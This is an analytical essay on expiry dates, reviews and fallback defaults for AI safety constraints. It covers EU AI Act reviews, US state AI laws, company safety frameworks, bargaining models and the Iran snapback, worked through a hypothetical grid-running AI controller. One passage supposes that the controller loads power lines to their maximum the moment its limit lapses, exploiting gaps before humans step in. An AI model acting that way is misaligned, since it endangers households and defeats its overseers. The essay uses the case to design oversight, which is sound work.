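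The chemical industry may not be impartial, even though it asked Congress to restore rules that cost it money. If Paul is right that the rules keep out new competitors, established companies would want them back whether or not the rules prevented attacks. The most credible statements are Daniel's remark that little had changed and the BKA's admission that it could find no link, because each went against the speaker's interest. Both suggest that a short lapse in a legal permission does little harm when companies want to continue and expect the law to return.

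That is only modest reassurance about safety constraints, because the harms they guard against are rare. Suppose the chemical programme prevented one major attack every 50 years. A six-month gap would then have about a 1 per cent chance of including that attack, and a two-year gap about 4 per cent. The country would almost certainly get through either gap unharmed even if the programme worked, so the absence of an attack is very weak evidence about whether it does. By contrast, tips about child abuse arrive by the thousand every month, so a serious fall would have been visible within weeks.

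For rare disasters, it is better to measure the warning signs. More than a third of chemical inspections found security gaps, for example, but the agency could no longer collect this evidence once the programme lapsed. The parties to the grid agreement could avoid losing such evidence by requiring the operator to record near misses whether or not the blackout limit is in force.

### A gap in the grid's limit

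In these cases people often went on as before. Four internet companies kept scanning, and no chemical plant had to remove its fences in August 2023. Habit, reputation and the expectation that the law would return probably helped.

An AI controller would not necessarily have any of these reasons for restraint. Suppose its software is designed to find the cheapest way to run the grid within the agreed limit. If the limit lapses at midnight on 31 December 2030, the controller could load the power lines to their maximum a minute later. This would require no hostile motive, only the same calculation without the limit. The operator could step in, but its staff might be asleep, and leaving the controller alone would save the operator money.

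Lawmakers work far more slowly. The EU took 119 days to restore an exemption that both the Parliament and the governments wanted in some form. A controller that makes one decision a minute would make 171,360 decisions in that time. If the yearly risk of a large blackout rose to 4 in 100, as in the earlier example, the chance of one during the gap would be about 1.3 per cent, or an average of one blackout in about 75 such gaps. The parties could therefore get through several lapses without a blackout and wrongly conclude that the limit was unnecessary.

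A backstop power like the one that preserved the export controls could prevent the gap. The grid agreement could let the regulator keep the last agreed limit in force on its own authority for up to six months. The regulator would have to use this power before the deadline, as Bush did, because a controller could exploit even an hour's delay. It should also keep its full powers to fine the controller and inspect its logs during those months, so that breaking the limit stays just as risky.

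The operator could object that a regulator with this power has no reason to negotiate, and the 17 years of emergency export controls support that objection. The agreement could let the regulator use the power only once per term and require the consent of the operator or the consumer groups for any further extension. But if both refused, the limit would still lapse six months later.

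## Which AI laws and company safety frameworks carry expiry dates or reviews?

Most of the dates in AI laws and company safety frameworks call for a review, and only a few end anything. What happens if a date passes and nobody has acted varies a good deal:

| Provision | Next date | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: yearly assessment of banned and high-risk uses | Due in 2026 | Both lists stay as they are |
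| EU AI Act: wider reviews | August 2028 and August 2029 | The Act stays as it is |
| EU AI Act: the European Commission's powers to amend details | August 2029 | The powers continue for five more years |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | July 2027 | The Act ends |
| Colorado: companies' chance to correct a violation before the state takes action | January 2030 | The chance ends |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: developers review their own safety frameworks | Every year (New York from 2027) | The frameworks stay as they are |

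### Reviews under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has no expiry date. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and classes others, such as helping to decide whom to hire, as high-risk. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if the systems meet certain requirements. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas.

The Act's review clause, which the European Commission's *Article 112* gives in full, sets several deadlines for the Commission:

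- Once a year, it must assess whether the list of bans or the uses in Annex III need changing.
- By 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, it must report on whether Annex III needs new areas, whether more systems should carry transparency duties, and how well supervision works. By the same date it must also evaluate the AI Office, its own unit for enforcing parts of the Act.
- By 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, it must review the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it.
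- By 2 August 2031, it must assess how enforcement has gone.

The yearly assessment does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Those rules come closest to a safety specification for advanced AI, but the first scheduled review of their substance is the general review in 2029.

Article 112 sets no penalty for a late review. The European Parliament or a member state could take the Commission to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to act, but that would be a drastic response to an overdue report. If the Commission finds a problem, it must propose an amendment "if necessary", which would take effect only if Parliament and the Council passed it.

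### The first yearly assessment

The first assessment was due in August 2025. That June, Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (2025) that the Commission had postponed it because it was busy with the rules for general-purpose models, which were about to take effect. The Commission missed its new date too. In March 2026, it told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that it would finish in April (Bertuzzi, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, 2026).

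The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) appeared on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. Delays of that length are common in EU reviews, but this review is due every year, so the delay took up most of a cycle.

The evidence was older still. The Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025 and held a public consultation that closed on 18 July and drew 547 responses. It also searched an OECD database for AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, so the incident data left out almost the whole year before publication.

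The search produced 3,791 incidents. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, and the Commission picked out about 30 per cent, or roughly 1,100, for closer study. The database contains only brief summaries, mostly based on news coverage, so in some cases the Commission couldn't tell whether the Act applied. It often used phrases such as "substantial part" because it did not trust the data enough to give exact proportions.

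Before recommending a new ban, the Commission checks whether a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights and whether existing bans or other EU laws already cover it. It identified one potential gap, for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The Act's bans on systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities did not apply, because a deepfake generator does not manipulate its victims into doing anything.

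The Commission thought it was too early to judge most other subjects, because national authorities could not enforce the bans until August 2026 and the high-risk rules had not started. Most of the member states it consulted agreed. The Commission marked several subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots, debt collection and AI in critical infrastructure. Annex III covers infrastructure systems only if they are "safety components", and several respondents wanted it to include other systems that keep a service running.

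It was early to review the lists, but the Commission overstated the case for waiting. Slightly more than 10 per cent of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20 per cent wanted changes to Annex III. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as content with the lists. It also wrote that a fuller evaluation would be possible once the bans had applied for at least a year, although they had already applied for more than 15 months. Its better argument was that nobody had yet enforced the bans.

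The EU has since banned both kinds of system through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that the new bans have applied since 2 December. The yearly assessment probably did not cause them, because legislators and governments were already pressing for a ban in March, two months before the Commission published its findings. The Omnibus mentions the duty to keep the bans under review, but it justifies the new ones by the spread of "nudification" apps. The Commission may still have helped by telling Lagodinsky in March that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, which removed one reason to wait.

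The European Commission wrote that its next assessment was due in 2026. It is unclear whether it has completed that one.

### Powers that renew themselves

The Commission can't add a ban without new legislation, but it can change the uses listed in Annex III through a delegated act, a measure that Parliament and the Council have authorised it to adopt. It may add a use only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as great a risk as those already listed.

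The Commission has only a narrow power to add high-risk uses by delegated act, as therapy chatbots show. One member state asked whether they should count as high-risk, and many consultation respondents raised similar concerns. The Commission replied that some are medical devices, which have their own rules, and that the most harmful may already be banned. Most of the others did not fit any listed use. If they also fall outside all eight listed areas, the Commission cannot add them by delegated act, and it does not have to consider new areas until August 2028.

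Article 97 of the EU AI Act grants the Commission its delegated powers for five years from 1 August 2024. The powers renew automatically for another five years, unlike under an ordinary sunset clause, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end of the period.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the powers on any other day, so the deadline gives them no new authority. It does require the Commission to report on the powers nine months before the period ends, which gives both bodies an occasion to review them. Revoking the powers would not affect delegated acts already in force, so the Commission could lose its permission to rewrite the list while the constraints in it still applied.

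Parliament and the Council may have to decide whether the Commission should keep its powers before they see its fullest account of how the Act has worked, although they will have the reports due in 2028. They have until about the end of April 2029 to object to an extension, but the Commission's review of the whole Act is not due until August. The Commission's duty to assess the lists every year also lasts only until the delegation ends, so if Parliament refused to extend the powers, it would apparently end that duty too.

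The Omnibus left Article 112 unchanged but gave the Commission two more powers under Article 97, for five years from 27 July 2026. One lets it reduce the duties on certain high-risk products where other EU laws protect people at least as well. These powers also renew automatically if no one objects, so a power to loosen the rules can continue by default as easily as a power to tighten them. The grid's parties might accept automatic renewal if their regulator could only update technical definitions between negotiations, but the consumer groups would have good reason to refuse it if the regulator could also raise the blackout limit.

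### Postponed before they begin

The Omnibus is best known for delaying the high-risk rules. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Parliament and the Council explained that the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of rules would have applied.

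The Commission had proposed that the Annex III rules start six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027. Legislators preferred fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, though legislators have moved these dates once and could do so again.

The review dates stayed the same when the rules were delayed. Under the original timetable, the Commission's 2028 review could have drawn on two years' experience with the Annex III rules and one year with the product rules. It will now have eight months' experience with the Annex III rules and none with the product rules, which start on the day the review is due. The Commission could easily conclude again that it is too early to judge.

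The delay gives companies 16 more months to launch high-risk systems that may stay exempt after the rules take effect. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A company that launches a recruitment system in 2027 may never have to comply if it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

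In 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. The law was to start on 1 February 2026. According to Mondaq, legislators could not agree on how to amend it, so they postponed it to 30 June. Colorado then replaced the law.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law until after the court ruled on a request to block it. On 14 May, the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires developers and the companies that use their systems to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision, explain unfavourable results and offer a human review. They no longer have to assess the systems'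 impact or take steps to prevent discrimination.

Colorado's first AI law never applied, so legislators rewrote it without having seen it work. If they had let it start with a three-year term, they would have had complaints, compliance costs and perhaps some court cases to consider. A start date, unlike an expiry date, requires a rule's opponents to act if they want to stop it. But the Colorado law's opponents had two chances to act before anyone had to comply, and the people it was meant to protect did not yet have any protection they would notice losing.

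Like a stopgap extension, a postponement lets legislators put off a hard decision, but it keeps the rule out of force in the meantime. If the grid's parties agreed on a blackout limit and then delayed its start three times, the controller would run without that limit during all three delays, even though the signed agreement might reassure the public.

Colorado's new law contains a small sunset clause. For the law's first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct an alleged violation before taking action. After that, companies lose the grace period, but the other rules stay. It is one of the safer provisions to put an end date on, because enforcement becomes stricter if legislators forget about it.

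### Other American laws

Utah's AI Policy Act took effect in May 2024, and the whole statute was set to expire after one year. It required businesses to disclose in some situations that a customer was dealing with generative AI, and it set up a state office to study AI policy. In its 2025 session, the legislature moved the repeal date to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty, though legislators can hardly have learned much about how the Act was working after only one year.

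California and New York require AI companies to review their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review.

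These duties are easier to enforce than Article 112, because a state can fine a company that ignores them. But the company reviews its own framework and decides what to change, and SB 53 lets it weaken a commitment as long as it publishes a justification. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to update the law's definitions, such as "frontier model", which determine who has to comply, but the legislature can ignore its advice.

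Congress has debated a time-limited ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most such laws. Two senators negotiated a five-year version, but their deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The end date would have limited what the states gave up, since they would eventually have regained their powers. But ten years was about four times as long as ChatGPT had then existed. The usual risk of a sunset clause is that protections lapse when it expires, whereas here the risk would have come during the term, if Congress blocked state rules without passing any of its own. Expiry would have reduced that risk by letting states regulate again.

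President Trump renewed the effort to override state AI laws in an executive order in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and called for a federal framework that would override many of them, with exceptions that included child safety laws. The president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so broad pre-emption would still need an act of Congress. The order did not propose an end date for pre-emption.

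### Company frameworks and the EU code of practice

AI companies' safety frameworks describe which dangerous capabilities the companies will test for and which safeguards they will apply if they find them. OpenAI promised in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly since 2023.

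All three companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that a framework has become inadequate or that they are failing to follow it. The company usually has to notice such problems itself.

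Under the Omnibus, the Commission and a board of member-state representatives must "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether codes of practice achieve their aims, and the Commission must publish its view of whether the codes are adequate. The Omnibus does not define "regularly", so these evaluations have no clear deadline. However, providers of general-purpose models that break the Act now risk fines as well as embarrassment, because the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

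None of these frameworks expires if a company skips a review. The greater weakness is that a company can change its voluntary framework at any time without anyone else's consent. SB 53's rule about publishing changes does not fully solve this, because it covers the framework a developer publishes under that law, which may be a separate document from its voluntary policy.

### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

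Anthropic used to pledge in its policy that it would pause the development of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. It dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised to publish "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", setting out its goals for better safeguards, and regular "Risk Reports" on its models.

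Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious because a pause by one company protects the public only from that company's models, and the company might lose its influence over industry rules and customs. Outsiders could also learn more about present dangers from regular risk reports than from a pledge whose conditions might never arise.

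The case against the change is that a pledge to pause matters only when a company would lose a lot by pausing. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by stopping for a few months. In a close race no developer has a significant lead, so if all of them adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to stop. A close race is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners on testing. Critics can add that Anthropic removed the constraint before it had to bear the full burden of obeying it. Other developers and governments may now give less weight to the next voluntary promise from any company.

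Anthropic reconsidered its policy, gave its reasons and reached a decision, as a good review should. No expiry date or failed review was involved. But Anthropic was the only party to the commitment, so nobody who relied on the pledge had a vote. If the grid operator had written the blackout limit alone, it could have dropped the limit in the same way as soon as a rival began to run its lines harder. A specification agreed by several developers would partly address Anthropic's worry about competitors, because each would know that the others had to stop too, and none could rewrite it alone.

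## What should apply when a review fails?

Anthropic could rewrite its policy because nobody else had to agree. When several parties share a specification, any of them can refuse to renew or revise it, so they need to decide in advance what applies if they can't agree. Political economists call this default the reversion point.

Suppose the regulator, the grid operator and the consumer groups are still arguing over the blackout limit of 1 in 100 when the term ends on 31 December 2030. They could have written any of five defaults into the agreement:

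| Default | What applies from 1 January 2031 | Who gains from delay | Chance of a large blackout in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old constraint continues | The limit stays at 1 in 100 | Whoever prefers 1 in 100 to the likely new limit | 0.5 per cent |
| The constraint lapses | Only the licence and the courts restrain the operator | Usually the operator | 2 per cent |
| The permission to operate lapses | A backup controller and human dispatchers run the grid | Whoever wants the AI controller gone | 1.5 per cent |
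| A stricter fallback specification applies | The limit tightens to 1 in 150 | Whoever wants a strict limit and doesn't pay for it | 0.33 per cent |
| Two stopgap extensions, then one of the above | The limit stays at 1 in 100 for up to a year | At first, whoever likes the old limit; later, whoever likes the final default | 0.5 per cent |

The blackout figures assume that the operator runs the grid exactly at any limit. They also assume a yearly risk of 4 in 100 without a limit, as in the earlier examples, and 3 in 100 when the backup is in charge.

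On these figures, the stricter fallback looks best and the lapse worst. But the default also affects the terms of any agreement the parties reach. In the earlier example, the consumer groups signed at 2 in 100 because a lapse would have been worse. A party that gains from delay can often get what it wants by threatening to delay.

### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied how much a community spends when one body, the "agenda setter", drafts the budget and voters can only accept or reject it. For example, a school board proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, the district gets an amount set in advance by law. The worse that amount is for voters, the more they will put up with to avoid it.

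The blackout limit can work the same way. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no limit, to 10, meaning a limit so strict that the AI controller cannot run. The present limit of 1 in 100 counts as 5, and 1 in 150 counts as 6. The operator drafts the renewal and prefers 2. The consumer groups, whose consent it needs, prefer 6 because they think anything stricter would add too much to their bills. Each side dislikes a limit more the further it is from the one it prefers, whether stricter or looser. Equal distances in either direction are equally bad. For now, the regulator accepts whatever the other two agree on.

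If the default is d, the consumer groups accept any limit x that is at least as close to 6 as d is (|x − 6| ≤ |d − 6|). The operator then proposes the acceptable limit closest to 2.

| Default | Limits the consumer groups accept | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 only | 6 |
| 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 2 |

If the default is 5, the consumer groups reject anything below 5, so the operator can't improve on the present limit. If the default is 0, they accept 2 because it is closer to their favourite, 6. If the default is 10, they are indifferent between 10 and 2, since both are four steps from 6. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If the consumer groups said no, the operator could get their agreement by proposing 2.1 instead.

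A very strict default can therefore produce a lax renewal. A default of 10 is the worst for the operator, at eight steps from the limit it wants. But that doesn't help the consumer groups if they can't make an offer themselves. They get the strictest renewal when the default is the limit they want. Only a default between 5 and 7 gives them a stricter limit than they already have, and a default of 8 gives them a laxer one.

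Romer and Rosenthal had a similar worry about sunset laws when Congress was considering a bill to review federal programmes from a zero base at least every five years. They warned that if committees were too busy to review programmes properly, an agency whose work nobody wanted to lose could use the threat of a zero budget to get more money. For important programmes, they expected a default budget above zero to control spending better.

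Oregon later provided a test of this model. Its school districts could spend a default amount without asking the voters, based on each district's 1916 spending plus 6 per cent a year. For many districts this was zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990 the state instead guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited how far school boards could use the default to win approval for relatively large budgets. The result supports the model, but it comes from elections in which thousands of voters could not bargain with the board, whereas consumer groups can bargain with a grid operator.

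### Who may propose and who must agree

The model covers a single vote, with no later renewals. Only one participant may make proposals, that participant knows exactly what the others will accept, and nobody trades concessions on other subjects. Changing these assumptions changes which defaults are attractive.

If the consumer groups drafted the renewal, they would propose the strictest limit, up to 6, that the operator would accept. That would be 4 with a default of 0 and 6 with a default of 10. With a default of 5, the limit would be 5 whoever drafts. If a coin toss decided who drafted, the limit would be either 2 or 4 with a default of 0, and either 2 or 6 with a default of 10. Extreme defaults make the right to propose more valuable, so the parties may argue over who drafts before they discuss blackouts. If both sides could make counter-offers until the deadline, the limit would probably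 fall somewhere between those figures, closer to the one preferred by the side with less to fear from the default.

Suppose the regulator wants a strictness of 4 and also has a veto. If the operator drafts and all three must agree, the renewals in the table stay the same, because the consumer groups are always at least as hard to satisfy as the regulator. But if any two of the three could adopt a renewal, the operator could leave out the consumer groups and need only the regulator's agreement. With a default of 5, the regulator would accept anything from 3 to 5, so the limit would drop to 3.

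A very strict default leads to a strict renewal only if someone with a veto would tolerate that default, so adding a veto can also make such a default work. Suppose one group with a veto represents households with ventilators and wants a strictness of 9. With a default of 10, it would refuse anything below 8, so the operator would have to offer 8 instead of 2. With a default of 0, the same group would accept 2 like everyone else.

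The consumer groups may also fear blackouts more than high bills. If they minded a limit that was too lax twice as much as one that was too strict by the same amount, a default of 10 would lead to renewal with a limit of 4, which is still laxer than the present limit.

Under Romer and Rosenthal's assumptions, the parties never end up with a default that both would rather avoid. Real parties can, because they misjudge each other or quarrel about something else, as Congress did over Section 702. They should therefore choose a default that they could tolerate if it took effect, as well as use as a threat.

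### When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's default

An agreement that stays in force until the parties change it is also the default for their next negotiation. Economists have studied how this affects what people agree to, mostly in government budgeting, and they disagree about whether expiry helps.

*Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) makes a case for permanence. It compares programmes that continue until legislators change them, such as Medicare in the United States, with programmes that need new funding each period. In the model (earlier version in Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2012), two parties divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. One party, chosen at random, proposes a budget, and the other either accepts it or gets the default.

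When funding for a public good expires each period, the default is no public good. The responding party then has no bargaining power, and the proposer provides only as much as it wants. When funding continues by default, the responding party can refuse a cut and keep the last agreed level. The party that values the public good more therefore sets a higher level when it is the proposer, to protect against later periods when its opponent proposes.

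The formulas in the 2012 version show how large the difference can be. Suppose the budget is £100 million, and the parties on their own would spend £22 million and £20 million on the public good. The efficient level is higher, at £42 million, because each party ignores the benefit to the other. Suppose each also has an even chance of making the next proposal and values the next period at 90 per cent of this one. If the funding expires, the parties spend £22 million or £20 million, depending on who proposes. If it continues, spending settles between £40 million and £42 million.

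In this example both parties do better on average with continuing funding, even the one that cares less about the public good. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan found that this happens when the parties are patient, power changes hands often and their values are not too far apart. For the grid, this suggests that a continuing limit would protect the consumer groups in years when the operator had more influence with the government. The groups would then have less reason to demand an extremely strict limit whenever they had more influence.

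In that model, the parties' preferences never change, but people revise an AI specification mainly because conditions have changed. In *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) allowed preferences to change and found that the parties disagree more often when each agreement becomes the next default than when the default is fixed from outside.

In an earlier version, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) illustrate this with public spending in a recession. Every party may want to spend more for a while, but fiscal conservatives may still vote against an increase because they expect their opponents to block a return to lower spending once the economy recovers. Each party votes partly on the present question and partly to secure a good starting position for the next dispute.

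This makes disagreement self-reinforcing. If the parties often disagree, any default will last a long time, so each has more reason to defend the one it prefers, and they disagree even more. In an example from the first of these versions, by Dziuda and Loeper (2010), two parties want the same policy 64 per cent of the time, yet if they are patient enough, they almost never agree to change anything.

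The grid's parties could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a gas shortage makes all three want to loosen the limit to 2 in 100 for two winters. If the looser limit stayed in force until everyone agreed to change it, the consumer groups would be wise to refuse, because the operator could veto a return to 1 in 100. They could safely accept it if it ended automatically after the second winter. *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017), a summary of this research, likewise suggests that legislators might respond better to economic shocks if they could credibly commit to short-term measures.

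Both early versions recommend sunset clauses because they bring back the same default whatever the parties agree today, so the parties can vote on today's question without worrying about how it will affect the next vote. Any fixed default has this benefit, even if that default is itself a rule. For example, the original agreement could set a blackout limit of 1 in 150 as the fallback for every failed renewal, and this would work just as well.

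The parties still have to choose the fixed default carefully. The 2011 version finds that a single fixed default does slightly worse than a continuing one when conditions change and stay changed for a long time. It also finds that gridlock grows when more parties must agree, and that it disappears under simple majority rule, where one voter in the middle decides. Governments negotiating over advanced AI are unlikely to accept majority rule, so they would still face gridlock.

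Not every party will want a sunset clause, even one that benefits the parties as a group. In the 2010 version, a party vetoes the end date if it expects to win a favourable policy without one, because it wants that policy to be the next default. A party that would otherwise lose the vote may offer an end date to get its opponent to agree.

In *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016) look for a way to combine protection with flexibility. If all spending expires, the outcome depends on who makes the next proposal. If all of it continues, the parties face either that risk or gridlock. When there are only two periods and the parties can foresee changes, they can avoid both problems by combining a continuing base with temporary additions and cuts. Over more periods they need well-chosen sunset dates, and if they can't predict conditions, they need a rule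 that sets the spending for each possible situation.

The grid agreement could use either method. The limit of 1 in 100 could remain the base, with any tightening or loosening temporary unless the parties made it permanent. Or the default could be 1 in 100 if the operator had recorded at most three near misses a year, and 1 in 150 if it had recorded more. The operator would then have a reason to record fewer, so someone else would have to check the logs. A conditional default like this works only if the parties can list the relevant situations in advance, which is much easier for near misses on a grid than for what AI systems may be able to do in four years.

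These models also leave out irreversible harm, such as deaths in a blackout. This is a reason to give more weight to how dangerous a default would be, and less to how well it would get the parties to negotiate.

### The Iran deal's snapback

Diplomats tried a reversed default in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States agreed to lift sanctions in return. Western governments wanted the United Nations sanctions to come back if Iran broke the deal. Normally this would have required a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

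They therefore made the return of the sanctions the default, a design called snapback. Security Council Resolution 2231 set out the procedure:

1. Any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". It did not have to prove this first.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
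3. Unless the Council adopted that resolution, the earlier sanctions returned after the thirtieth day.

Britain, France or the United States could therefore complain and then veto the resolution needed to keep the sanctions lifted. The veto usually protects a country from new sanctions, but here it helped whoever wanted the old ones back. Snapback itself would expire with the rest of the resolution if nobody had used it by 18 October 2025.

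The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in August 2020. Most Council members said it could no longer do so because it had left, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. On 28 August, seven weeks before snapback would have expired, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks with the United States. In early September Iran reached an understanding with the UN's nuclear inspectors about resuming inspections, but warned that this would end if the sanctions returned.

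On 19 September, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Council's 15 votes. It needed nine, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the arrangement by six months also received four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Snapback worked as intended, since Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but it did not produce a new nuclear agreement by the deadline. Iran, Russia and China also rejected the restored sanctions as invalid, and sanctions have much less effect when large trading partners ignore them. The end date may even have made a compromise harder, because the three European governments would have lost their main threat if they had let the talks run past October without an extension.

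Parties to an AI specification could use snapback when they relax a limit. For example, the grid's parties might loosen their limit from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 after several good years. Any party could later file a complaint, and the old limit would return after 30 days unless every party voted to keep the looser one. This would make it safer for the consumer groups to agree to the looser limit, but they could also threaten a complaint to get lower bills. The parties could require an independent engineer to confirm that each complaint concerned a real change in blackout risk. They should also state whether a party that has left the agreement can still complain.

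### Stopgap extensions

Of the two proposals in 2025 for a six-month extension, the European one required Iran to do something in return, while the Russian and Chinese one mainly gave the negotiators more time. More time helps if the parties are close to an agreement or are waiting for evidence. A three-month extension makes sense if the grid's engineers need ten more weeks to compare the world model with the past year's records, but it will probably change little if the operator and the consumer groups simply disagree about how much risk households should bear.

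The parties also have to decide whether each extension needs fresh consent. If it does, any of them can refuse, as the House of Representatives did with Section 702 in June 2026. If extensions are automatic, those who prefer the old terms will wait for the final deadline. For example, if a tighter limit would cost the operator £4 million a year, two automatic six-month extensions would save it £4 million, so it would want about that much in concessions before signing on time.

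One solution is to make waiting less profitable. The operator could pay £2 million into a fund for household batteries with each extension, or the limit could tighten slightly each time. If the new limit was likely to be looser, the consumer groups would have a reason to wait, and the operator would want a similar provision against them. The parties won't know in 2027 which situation they will face in 2030, so they may find it easier to agree on terms that are fair to both sides.

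A specification still needs a final default, however many stopgaps it allows. If the limit lapses after the second extension, the operator can make the same threat in December 2031 that it could have made in December 2030.

### A default for the grid controller

Letting the limit lapse seems the worst default for the grid. It mainly pressures the consumer groups, who would then accept a strictness of 2 in the model, and it leaves households with the highest risk if the talks fail. An end date works much better for exceptions to the limit, such as the looser limit for two winters, because the protection returns when the exception ends.

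Ending the controller's permission, by contrast, ensures that the AI system doesn't run on terms nobody has approved, and it gives the operator a strong reason to negotiate. The main objection is that stopping may itself be dangerous. If the backup has a yearly blackout risk of 3 in 100, switching to it triples the risk the parties accepted in 2027. The operator may also have no safe way to switch over, which is a separate engineering problem.

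The threat of ending a permission is also weak when stopping the system would be dangerous. If everyone knows that switching off the controller would endanger patients, the operator can expect the regulator to grant a last-minute extension, and the consumer groups may accept poor terms to avoid the stop. Ending the permission works better where nobody yet depends on the system. A developer that has to halt the training of an unreleased model loses time and money, but the halt doesn't cut off a hospital's power.

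Stopping the controller can still be right for the grid when the doubt is about the controller itself. If reviewers find that the world model was badly wrong and the controller's true risk is 6 in 100 a year, the backup is safer, whatever limit the parties prefer. The agreement could therefore end the permission when the operator can't show that the controller meets the current limit, and use a milder default when the parties only disagree about the next limit.

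Keeping the old limit is the simplest of the milder defaults. Critics can reasonably object that it removes the pressure to review, and the late and missing reviews in Britain and the EU support that objection. The gridlock that Dziuda and Loeper describe is a further reason for concern. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act, which renew automatically unless someone objects, carry much the same risk.

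But the parties can put pressure on each other without putting the limit at risk. For example, the regulator could refuse to approve any increase in the operator's prices until independent reviewers had published their report. This would make the operator supply its data on time, though it would give the consumer groups a reason to obstruct the reviewers. A fixed timetable, with reviewers whom neither side can dismiss, would limit that obstruction. If the parties still disagree after the review, keeping 1 in 100 may be a fair result. In the model, any default from 2 to 6 stays where it is, even under pressure to review, because neither side can move it without making the other worse off.

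The old limit is a poor default when it no longer measures the danger. Suppose the operator has installed a much more capable controller that avoids large blackouts by cutting off small towns in turn. The controller could meet the 2027 limit while doing something none of the parties had agreed to. A stricter fallback specification could cover this case if it also capped small outages and restricted the new controller to functions engineers had already checked.

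Such a fallback should be only moderately strict. In the model, a fallback at 6 leads to a renewal at 6, while one at 8 leads to a renewal at 4, because the consumer groups pay for the extra strictness in their bills and will accept a much looser limit to avoid it. The agreement could bar the operator from passing those costs on to them. If the consumer groups then disliked a fallback of 8 only as much as a limit half a step from their favourite, they would refuse any renewal below 5.5.

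The operator would anticipate this in 2027. A fallback at 6 gives the consumer groups what they want if the talks fail, so they would have no reason to compromise in 2030. In return for signing, the operator might demand a looser limit for the first term or a fallback of 5.5. It could also ask for the fallback to last only a year, after which the old limit would return. The consumer groups would then have something to lose by waiting, and the operator would still bear a year of extra costs.

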